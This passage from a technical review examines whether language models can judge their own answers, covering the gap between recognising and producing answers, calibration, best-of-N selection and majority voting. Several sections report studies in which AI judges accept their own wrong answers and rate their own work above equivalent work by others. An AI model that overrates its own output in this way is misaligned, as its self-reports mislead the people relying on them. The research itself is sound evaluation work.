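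A judge can be accurate but useless, as GPT-4 was in graph colouring. It judged 72% of the colourings correctly, although it could produce a correct one only 16% of the time. It achieved this accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, and it accepted correct colourings no more often than incorrect ones. In Blocksworld, correct plans passed more than four times as often as incorrect ones, and performance improved.

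In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted right solutions nearly eight times as often as wrong ones, so using it as a simple filter should have helped. However, having GPT-4 judge its answers and retry the rejected ones solved two fewer puzzles than a single try, though a difference that small could be chance. This procedure also differs from a filter because each rejected answer changes the next prompt. Stechly and colleagues found many errors in GPT-4's criticisms, and wrong criticism can make the next attempt worse. GPT-4 may also have accepted its own mistakes more often than it accepted wrong solutions in the separate test that measured its acceptance rates.

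GPT-4 often produced a correct answer when it had several attempts. When it answered the same question up to 25 times and a program checked its answers without criticising them, it solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles, 44% of the graph colourings and 72% of the Blocksworld problems.

These results come from older models. Stechly and colleagues tested only GPT-4, and the newest models in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* date from April 2024. Current models may judge better, since larger or stronger models generally did in both *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* and *Mind the Gap*, but neither paper shows how much better.

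### Facts

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions, because a model either knows the answer or doesn't. On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, no model gained as much as one point. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41% correctly and gained at most 0.3 points. However, these tests used only the immediate "Correct" or "Incorrect" verdicts, which had also been unreliable in mathematics.

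In May 2026, Davidson and colleagues found a clear gap between judging and producing factual answers by controlling what the models had learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. During training, they asked each model to supply the answer, to confirm the correct answer and to reject a wrong one.

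All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could reliably confirm that Hoibalbali was the cure but almost never name it when asked. The gap closed in most models with more training. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

The objection that a model must know a fact to check it is only partly right. Recognizing a fact requires some exposure to it in training, but less than recalling it does. The gap between the two is widest for facts that appear a few times in the training data, and it disappears for facts that never appear there and for facts the model recalls reliably.

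GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on real facts from 2002 to 2024. Both did well on recent closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report, much worse on winning lottery numbers, and in between on basketball scores. For games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but when checking a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Raising the models' reasoning effort hardly changed how accurately they recalled or checked facts.

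If GPT 5.4 judged its own answers equally well, a filter would keep 40 of every 50 right scores and 6 of every 50 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 50% to 87%. But Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong scores themselves and did not test best-of-N. A model's own wrong scores are usually ones to which it assigns a high probability, so it would probably accept them more often than wrong scores from someone else.

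Their other tests support this concern. After they changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct, so as judges they couldn't tell the current answer from the outdated one. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were less likely to reject a wrong song for a given position in the American music charts if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

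Tests on models' own answers show much smaller gains. In Jiang and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-3.5 improved from 67.1% to 69.2% and Llama-2 70B from 53.2% to 56.4%. These were the paper's only two significant gains. GPT-4-turbo improved by only 0.2 points. The evidence that models recognise more facts than they recall is strong, but it doesn't show that they can filter their own answers nearly as well.

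### Summaries and other writing

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early OpenAI study of self-judging on longer text. The researchers trained models to write summaries that answered a question about a passage, say whether a summary had flaws, and describe those flaws. For example, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the summary should mention that the kingdom was in a video game.

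Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms of their own summaries, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Large models could also use the criticisms to improve a summary, particularly when they wrote several criticisms and kept the one they rated most helpful. Small models did not improve their summaries this way.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models detect flawed answers with how well they explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up as models grew, so a model may give a useful low rating without being able to justify it. These models learned to judge from examples written by people, so the results don't show how well a model without that training would rate answers if asked.

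Jiang and colleagues tested models without special training on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel article, and had GPT-4 score the answers out of 10. Letting a model choose among its own answers raised scores by at most 0.19 points, which wasn't statistically significant. There may be even less to gain in fiction, where model judges agreed with human experts only 58% of the time in the comparison described earlier.

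*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) claims that if a person and a model produce equally good answers, the person will understand such answers better. It is often cited as evidence for a broader claim, that models write better than they judge. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, reading comprehension and summarisation. On 10 of them, at least one of the models did better than people at producing answers and worse than people at selecting the correct one from a list.

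A model that judges worse than a person can still rank its own drafts better than chance. The paper doesn't test this, because the candidates in those selection tasks were not the model's own drafts. But it gives another example of how much accuracy depends on the wrong options. When GPT-4 had to choose the correct summary of a news article, it was right 100% of the time if the other summaries were about something else, and 19% of the time if they contained subtle errors. Once a filter has removed the obviously bad drafts, choosing among the rest is the harder version of this task.

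### How quickly the gap closes

If a model trains on the answers it accepts, its mistakes change, and the gap can change with them. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of writing, judging and training with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for all sizes. This matches the prediction from the discussion of *Planning in LLMs*. On the harder MATH problems, the gap took four rounds to fall that far. When the 7-billion-parameter model gave immediate verdicts instead of written justifications, its gap on GSM8K was nearly gone after one round.

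The gap is also a better measure of self-improvement than accuracy after training. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved in the first round by more than their gap could explain. The extra gain came from learning to write answers in the format the test required, not from judging.

By the formula above, the gap also falls to zero if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the answers are as good as they can be. After several rounds, the 7-billion model solved more problems when given a few attempts at each but fewer when given many, which suggests that it had settled on wrong answers to some problems. The decline with many attempts also occurred when the 72-billion model was the judge, because it too accepted some wrong answers, which the smaller model learned to repeat. There was no such decline when Song and colleagues filtered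 with known answers.

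## How far can a model's ratings of its own work be trusted?

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether a filter needs only the order of the ratings or also their exact values.

### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings are calibrated if they match how often answers are right. For example, when a calibrated judge gives answers an 80% chance of being right, 80% of them are right. Ratings discriminate if right answers tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. A judge can have either property without the other.

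Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers with similar ratings, find the gap between the average rating and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. They measure discrimination with the AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets a higher rating than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a judge that rates every right answer above every wrong one.

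Suppose three judges rate the same 100 answers, of which 60 are right:

| Ratings | ECE | AUROC | Right among the top-rated half | Right among answers rated 80% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 60% | none kept |
| 99% for right answers, 95% for wrong ones | 0.39 | 1.00 | 100% | 60% |
| 90% for 45 right and 5 wrong answers, 30% for the rest | 0 | 0.81 | 90% | 90% |

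The first judge is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same example. The second judge is badly overconfident about wrong answers, but the half it rates highest contains only right ones. A user who takes its ratings literally and sets a pass mark of 80% would keep all 100 answers and gain nothing. Best-of-N selection therefore only requires a judge that can discriminate, meaning it rates right answers above wrong ones, while a fixed pass mark also requires calibration.

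Anyone with a sample of answers known to be right or wrong can correct poor calibration by measuring how often answers with each rating are right and adjusting the ratings to match. This leaves the order of the ratings unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), such a correction cut the ECE of four models' stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less. It couldn't raise their AUROC, which was only 0.53 to 0.60.

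AUROC also shows how much a simple filter gains. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p and the user keeps the higher-rated of two answers, the kept answer is right with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC

The first term covers the case where both answers are right. The second covers the case where only one is right, and that answer is chosen with a probability equal to the AUROC. With p = 50%, an AUROC of 0.6 raises accuracy to 55%, and 0.8 raises it to 65%. The formula requires the AUROC for answers to the same question, but most of the measurements below pool answers to many questions.

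The distinction also applies to short stories, even though they are not right or wrong. A user needs only a ranking to pick the best of ten stories, but keeping every story rated 8 or higher also requires an 8 to mean the same thing each time.

### Asking whether an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, tested self-ratings on trivia, missing words, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. The models had up to 52 billion parameters and no chat training. A model first answered a question. The researchers then gave it a new prompt with the question and its proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The self-rating, called P(True), was the probability the model gave to "(A)".

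Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 worked examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved AUROC much less, which weakens the assumption that rated examples in the context make a model a good judge. They seem to help the model use the scale more than they help it distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Some of the advantage may come from the cutoff removing hard questions, since the comparison pools answers to different questions. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, mostly when answers were short. Smaller models' answers were easier for all the models to classify as right or wrong, which fits the later finding that mistakes are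 harder to detect when a better model writes the answer.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. For the largest model, the AUROC was 0.86 on trivia, but only 0.61 on filling in missing words when it had trained on trivia alone. These predictions can help a user decide which questions to give the model, but they can't help choose between two answers to the same question, because the prediction is the same for both.

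Chat training makes calibration worse. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, before and after chat training. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 points but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answer probabilities by 13 points.

### Measurements on recent models

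The strongest recent models can give useful estimates of how likely their answers are to be right. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions and gave such an estimate for each answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, exact words in books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

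The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better and reflects both calibration and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each scored 0.103, about the same as a human tester with internet access (0.105). Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367.

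Ratings can also be far too high and still be informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed unclear problems and those already solved, 87 remained. The model's forecasts averaged 62%, but it solved only nine problems (10%). It did better on problems with higher forecasts, solving 4 of the 17 with forecasts of 75% or more (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.71, although nine successes are too few to measure it precisely.

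Smaller models are much worse at predicting how good their answers will be. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models with 0.9 to 120 billion parameters to predict, before answering, whether another model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad". The larger models, particularly those trained to reason at length, did fairly well. The smaller ones often did no better than guessing, because some were overconfident and others underconfident.

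Ashley and colleagues then gave each model a report card with its most common grade on each of five sets of questions. This raised the accuracy of the predictions by up to 55 points on average. Fine-tuning on past grades also helped most of the small models, by up to 52 points. But a model can make its predictions much more accurate by recognising the type of question and repeating its usual grade for that type.

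Forecasts also leave out what a judge can learn from the finished answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that confidence stated after solving a problem usually distinguishes correct from incorrect answers better than confidence stated beforehand. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.79.

A model can contain useful information about its mistakes that its stated ratings don't show. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters rate their confidence near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, simple detectors trained on the models' internal states reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8.

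### Why a judge approves its own mistakes

GPT 5.4 might accept its own wrong basketball scores too readily, because a model has the same misconceptions when it judges as when it writes. The same concern applies to any model that judges its own work.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a popular misconception 36% of the time, and an unusual wrong answer 4% of the time. When it judges these answers, it accepts the misconception 90% of the time and the unusual answer 15% of the time. It therefore accepts 82.5% of its own wrong answers, because most of them are the misconception. A researcher who tested the judge on equal numbers of the two wrong answers would measure an acceptance rate of only 52.5%.

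Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this effect on questions about medical images. Six small open models judged their own answers in a fresh context and accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six models without being told which model wrote them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. With odds that much higher, a judge that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

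When Jin and colleagues asked a model to answer again without seeing its first answer, it made the same mistake or a compatible one 79% of the time, so the judges were not just agreeing with an answer in front of them. Medical images may be an especially hard case. In a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on the medical questions than on general ones.

Some misconceptions are common to many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overestimate the accuracy of weaker models because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. The effect is strongest within a model family. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models shared confident wrong answers more often than chance would explain, though the comparison used only 46 science questions.

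### Do judges prefer their own text?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text above text by others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked it to self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own text from other text. All three models tested could do this more than half the time. When fine-tuning made the models better or worse at it, their self-preference rose or fell accordingly.

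A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply be writing better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate reference judgments of their quality. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) uses questions with known answers. DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answer over another model's 73% of the time, but its answer was better 66% of the time. Weaker models tended to underrate their own answers.

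Even on questions with known answers, a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it prefers its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by taking cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replacing it with a similarly poor answer from a third model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original choice was no evidence of self-preference.

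Only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in four earlier experimental designs remained after this control. On the 2024 study's news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than their own inferior ones. Some larger models still favoured their own outputs. On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of being chosen, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

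Roytburg and colleagues' result changes the explanation for why a judge keeps wrong answers more than the consequence for the proposal. A judge that can't recognise a wrong answer will keep it, whether or not the judge favours its own work. Their control also measures something different from Jin and colleagues' comparison, because Roytburg's judges always saw a better answer next to the bad one, while Jin's had to notice the error unaided.

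*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect in current models. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. All eight models, on average, ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, with a mean difference of 1.22 places.

This comparison controls for answer quality, but not for differences in the judges' criteria. A model that gives more weight to thoroughness will probably write thorough answers and rank them highly. The study also had no completed review by doctors, so the other seven judges could have been wrong. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no positive self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges whose scores barely separated good work from bad.

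If a model overrates all of its own drafts by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, though a weak draft can still clear a fixed pass mark. The ranking can change when the amount varies between drafts. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judges score text higher when they assign it a high probability, so a judge may rate the drafts most typical of its own style above the others.

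### Length, position and tone

In the clinical test, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the writer and the order of presentation. Longer answers may be more complete, but Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions. A judge with this bias would favour the longest of the ten short stories.

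The order in which a judge sees answers can also affect how it compares them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which changing the order changed the ranking. Users can ask again with the order reversed and treat any disagreement as a tie, which doubles the number of judgments needed. In the clinical test, order didn't explain the self-preference, which was still 1.22 places after correcting for order.

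Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the models used to score answers during chat training tend to give higher scores to confident wording, whether or not the answer is right. This would encourage chat models to sound confident. A judge with the same bias could rank a confident mistake above a hesitant correct answer.

### Ways of asking for a rating

The clinical test collected both scores from 0 to 5 and rankings, which gave different pictures. The table shows how five judges treated their own answers compared with how the other judges treated the same answers:

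| Judge | Places higher in the ranking | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher. A judge's overall strictness affects its raw scores but not its rankings. Scores also tend to bunch together. The weakest model in the test got about 66% of the available points, and Ashley and colleagues found that grades varied less when the judge saw one answer at a time.

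Direct comparison therefore suits choosing the best draft, but it doesn't show whether that draft is any good. It also takes more judgments. Comparing every pair among ten stories takes 45, or 90 if the model judges each pair in both orders, while scoring each story separately takes ten.

Using the probability a model assigns to a rating word, such as "True", avoids some of the overconfidence in the ratings it states. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked chat models about every option in each MMLU question, including the three wrong ones. The average calibration error (ECE) was 0.29 for P(True), 0.50 for phrases from "very low" to "very high", and 0.61 for stated percentages. But better calibration may not help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave its own choices an average probability of 97% when 53%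 were right. Its stated confidence averaged 55%, but the AUROC, which measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.65 for both the probabilities and the stated confidence.

Reasoning before giving a verdict has mixed effects. In the mathematics tests of the previous section, adding a short justification made a harmful filter useful. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5 had a lower (better) Brier score with standard reasoning effort (0.117) than with low effort (0.141), but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably among Qwen models.

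A rubric, or list of criteria, made little difference to self-preference in the clinical test. The bias was 1.22 places with the rubric and 1.26 without it, and the two versions agreed on 91.5% of pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a different kind of model built for such judgments. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort.

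Hiding authorship removes only some forms of bias. In the clinical test, showing the writers' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Whether an answer appears as the model's own turn in a conversation matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers either in the model's turn or in the user's message. Confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn, by 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. So pasting a story into a new conversation, as the user in the first example did, should give a less inflated rating than asking about it in the conversation where the model wrote it.

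### What averaging can and can't remove

A rating can be written as

rating = quality + b + e

where b is an error that the judge repeats each time it sees the answer, and e is a random error that changes from one verdict to the next. If b, e and quality are independent, the average of k verdicts has an error variance of

Var(b) + Var(e)/k

Averaging more verdicts reduces the random error e but not the bias b, which includes any shared misconception or preference for long stories. If quality, b and e all have a variance of 1, one verdict has a correlation of 0.58 with quality. The average of four has a correlation of 0.67, and no number of verdicts can raise it above 0.71.

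Different judges help only as far as their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, with n judges and an average error correlation c, is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)

This makes ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 4.8. Copies of one model share all their training, so their errors are probably much more correlated.

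Reducing b requires a different kind of check. Jin and colleagues had the model answer the question again without seeing its first answer, and used any disagreement to find a visible detail that would decide between the two answers. The model then examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers that the judge had accepted, but overturned 12% of the right ones. A refined version accepted 14.6 percentage points fewer wrong answers than the best competing method that judged without seeing the proposed answer. The check can't start when the second answer repeats the original mistake.

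## Does choosing the best-rated of several answers help?

A model that accepts many of its own mistakes can still be a useful judge if the answers it picks are better than a single try. The simplest way to test this is best-of-N, where the model, without being changed, generates N answers and picks the one it rates highest.

The ratings can cost much more than the answers. If the model writes S answers and checks each one V times, the total cost, counted in answers, is

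S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of an answer. A one-word rating of a short story adds little, but a careful check of a mathematical solution can be as long as the solution. With λ = 1, checking 16 answers 32 times each brings the cost to that of 528 answers.

The main alternative to choosing the best-rated answer is a majority vote, which doesn't require checking the answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a vote over 40 samples raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

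### Two hundred answers, ten thousand checks

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) tested self-rating with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The model wrote 200 answers to each question and checked each answer up to 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors, and judged it right or wrong. The answer's rating was the share of checks in which the model judged it right.

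If the top answers had nearly equal ratings but disagreed, the model compared them in pairs. It looked for the points where the two answers diverged and judged which was right at each. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the answer that won the most pairings was the final choice.

The table shows how many questions each method got right. LiveBench is a collection of mathematics and reasoning questions, and the AIME set is a single exam.

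| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench mathematics (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Commonest of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Commonest of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Best-rated of 200, without paired comparisons | 7 | 457 | 125 | 94 |
| Best-rated of 200, with paired comparisons | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

The full method beat the vote on all four sets, by 22 questions on LiveBench reasoning but by only 7 of 500 on MATH. Zhao and colleagues ran the experiment once because of its cost, so the smaller differences could be chance. Without the paired comparisons, self-rating did slightly worse than the vote on MATH. The three top-rated answers there had ratings averaging nearly 90%, so the ratings did little to distinguish them.

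On a sample of AIME answers, the model checked more accurately when the prompt asked for the rewriting step. It rejected 7% of the right answers and accepted 7% of the wrong ones, and these rates rose to 11% and 12% when the prompt left that step out.

The 10,000 checks for one AIME question use about 13,000 tokens each, or about 130 million in total, which cost about $650 at the prices of the time. Dropping the weakest answers after ten checks and keeping at most 15 answers that reach the same result lowers the cost to about $200.

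The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash gained less from judging its own work. It solved 5 AIME questions with this method and 3 with the vote, 445 MATH problems compared with 440, and 104 LiveBench mathematics questions compared with 92. On LiveBench reasoning, it solved 84 questions with either method.

### When the right answer is in the minority

With enough answers, a vote settles on the final answer the model is most likely to give, which can be right even if the model is usually wrong. For example, if 30% of the answers are right and the other 70% are spread over dozens of different mistakes, the right answer wins. But if 50% of the answers share one misconception, the misconception wins, and drawing more answers makes this more certain.

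*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) measures the difference on 472 GSM8K problems for which a model's 32 answers included both right and wrong ones. The vote picked a right answer 99.7% of the time when most of the answers were right, but only 19.3% of the time when most were wrong, slightly less often than picking at random (21.7%).

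One of the AIME questions in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* shows what a judge can add. It asks for the number of ways to choose three non-negative whole numbers that sum to 300 and satisfy a second equation. The right answer is 601, and Gemini reached it in only one of its 200 attempts. These were some of its final answers:

| Final answer | Attempts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (right) | 1 | 0.98 |
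| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 124 | 0.36 |

The most common answer was 1, and the highest-rated was 601. A vote weighted by the ratings would still have chosen 1, because the 124 attempts that gave it, with ratings near 0.36, add up to far more than the single 0.98 for 601. Best-of-N ignores how often an answer occurs, so it can find a right answer that appears only once, but it can also pick one overrated mistake over any number of right answers.

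Choosing the best-rated answer works better than choosing the most common one when the most common answer is wrong and the judge rates at least one right answer above every wrong one. When the most common answer is already right, the judge can't improve the result and could make it worse by rating a wrong answer highest.

### What happens as sampling and checking grow

Accuracy rose most when Zhao and colleagues increased both the number of answers and the number of checks. On AIME, a vote over 10,000 answers was no more accurate than a vote over 50, while accuracy with self-rating kept rising up to 200 answers, the most they tried.

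A larger batch is more likely to contain a right answer, but it also contains more wrong answers that could fool the judge. To isolate the second effect, one experiment used only questions where the batch contained at least one right answer and the vote was not already right. With the number of checks per answer fixed, accuracy on these questions rose as the batch grew, although the extra wrong answers would be expected to lower it.

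Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling. Their explanation is that some right answers are argued better than others, and a larger batch more often contains one with a clear and rigorous argument, which is easier to verify. In terms of Iyengar's result about large batches, Gemini gave its very highest ratings mostly to right answers. This may not hold for other models or questions. On LiveBench's olympiad problems, the best-rated answer was right 22.7% of the time and the most common answer 25.0%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to an unusual question format that their checks didn't suit.

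### The ceiling, and what the judge loses

No method of selection can return an answer that the model didn't write. Accuracy after selection is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(right answer chosen) = P(right answer drawn) × P(right answer chosen | right answer drawn)

Gemini's 200 attempts included a right answer for 11 of the 15 AIME questions. The judge chose a right answer for 8 of those 11, giving an overall score of 8/15, or 53%. A perfect judge could have gotten the other three right, but solving the remaining four would have required more attempts or a better model.

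The difference between the first probability and the final accuracy measures what the judge loses. The table gives it in percentage points for several of the question sets:

| Questions | Right answer drawn | Commonest answer right | Best-rated answer right | Lost by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 99.0% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 |
| AIME | 73.3% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 20.0 |
| Zebra puzzles (logic) | 97.8% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 30.4 |
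| Spatial reasoning | 95.6% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 48.9 |
| Web of Lies (logic) | 100.0% | 75.5% | 91.8% | 8.2 |

For spatial reasoning, the judge missed about half of the right answers available. On some benchmarks, however, the share of questions with a right answer among the 200 attempts overstates what the model can solve, because guessing can produce one. A Web of Lies question asks for three yes-or-no answers, which allows only eight possible replies, so 200 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so a right one among 200 attempts is better evidence that the model can solve the problem.

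### Newer models and paired comparisons

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on paired comparisons, which were only a tie-breaker for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and tests them on newer models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each comparison, the model sees two of its own answers and scores both from 1 to 10. A win counts for more if the scores are far apart. Each answer first meets a few opponents. Later rounds pair answers with similar records, as in a chess tournament, because those comparisons are the most useful for ranking the best answers.

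With 16 answers per problem, comparing answers with each other did better than scoring each one separately. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B went from 66.1% to 73.3% and Qwen3-4B from 39.4% to 46.1%. On HMMT, a mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B gained 10 points, which is only three of 30 problems. The gains were largest on hard problems. On the hard part of another programming test, GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% with one try and 63.9% with 48 comparisons among 16 answers.

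Separate scores failed because they bunched together, as GPT-3's ratings of taglines did in 2022. For one problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of its 16 programs a 10. For another, only one of the 16 programs was correct. The correct program received an 8 when scored separately, while a wrong one received a 10, but it won its paired comparisons and ranked first.

Programming is a useful test case because whole programs, like short stories, are difficult to vote on. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed eight fixes for each bug and then judged them by reading only the bug report and the proposed changes. Choosing the first fix resolved 26.3% of the bugs. Choosing the fix with the highest score when the model rated each one separately resolved 28.3%, and choosing the winner when it compared fixes in pairs resolved 33.3%.

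### The same budget spent differently

These comparisons mostly fix the number of answers and leave out the compute used for checks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) includes it, using the formula at the start of this section. At small and medium compute budgets, using all the compute to generate more answers and taking a vote worked better than using some of it for checks.

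When Llama-3.3-70B judged its own solutions to MATH problems, it needed four times as much computation to match the vote's best result and 64 times as much to improve on it by 1.7%. On GPQA, a 2.5% gain took 256 times as much computation, and because the test had only 64 questions, that gain is at most one or two more right answers. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, also needed four times as much computation to match the vote on AIME problems, and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%.

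This fits the results from Gemini 1.5 Pro. At λ = 1, generating 200 answers and checking each one 50 times takes as much compute as generating 10,200 answers, and a vote over 10,000 AIME answers was no better than a vote over 50. Voting is the better use of a small compute budget, but it soon stops improving, and checking is worth the compute only after that.

Singhi and colleagues also studied how to divide a large computing budget between generating answers and checking them. Their results suggest that a user with 16 times the budget should generate about five times as many answers and check each about three times as often. The judge here had first trained on checks written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so the best division may differ for an untrained judge. That training also helped the judge reach the same accuracy with up to 16 times less computation than without it.

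A judge that reasons at length may in effect be solving the problem again. To check for this, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) proposes having the judge also answer each question without seeing the candidate answers. The paper tests this on questions about videos, with one model judging another's answers. On one benchmark, the judge's own answers were more accurate than the ones it selected, so the selection step did not help. When a model judges itself, its fresh answer is just another draft, and the vote already counts those.

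A user could also let the model think for longer before giving a single answer. The evidence on this alternative is limited. Zhao and colleagues compared their results with published scores for o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length. A single answer from o1-preview solved 7 AIME questions, 428 MATH problems, 131 LiveBench mathematics questions and 95 reasoning questions. These totals were all lower than those for Gemini's best-rated answers, by a large margin on MATH and slightly on the others. But when they ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench reasoning, well above Gemini's 69%, and only 26% on AIME.

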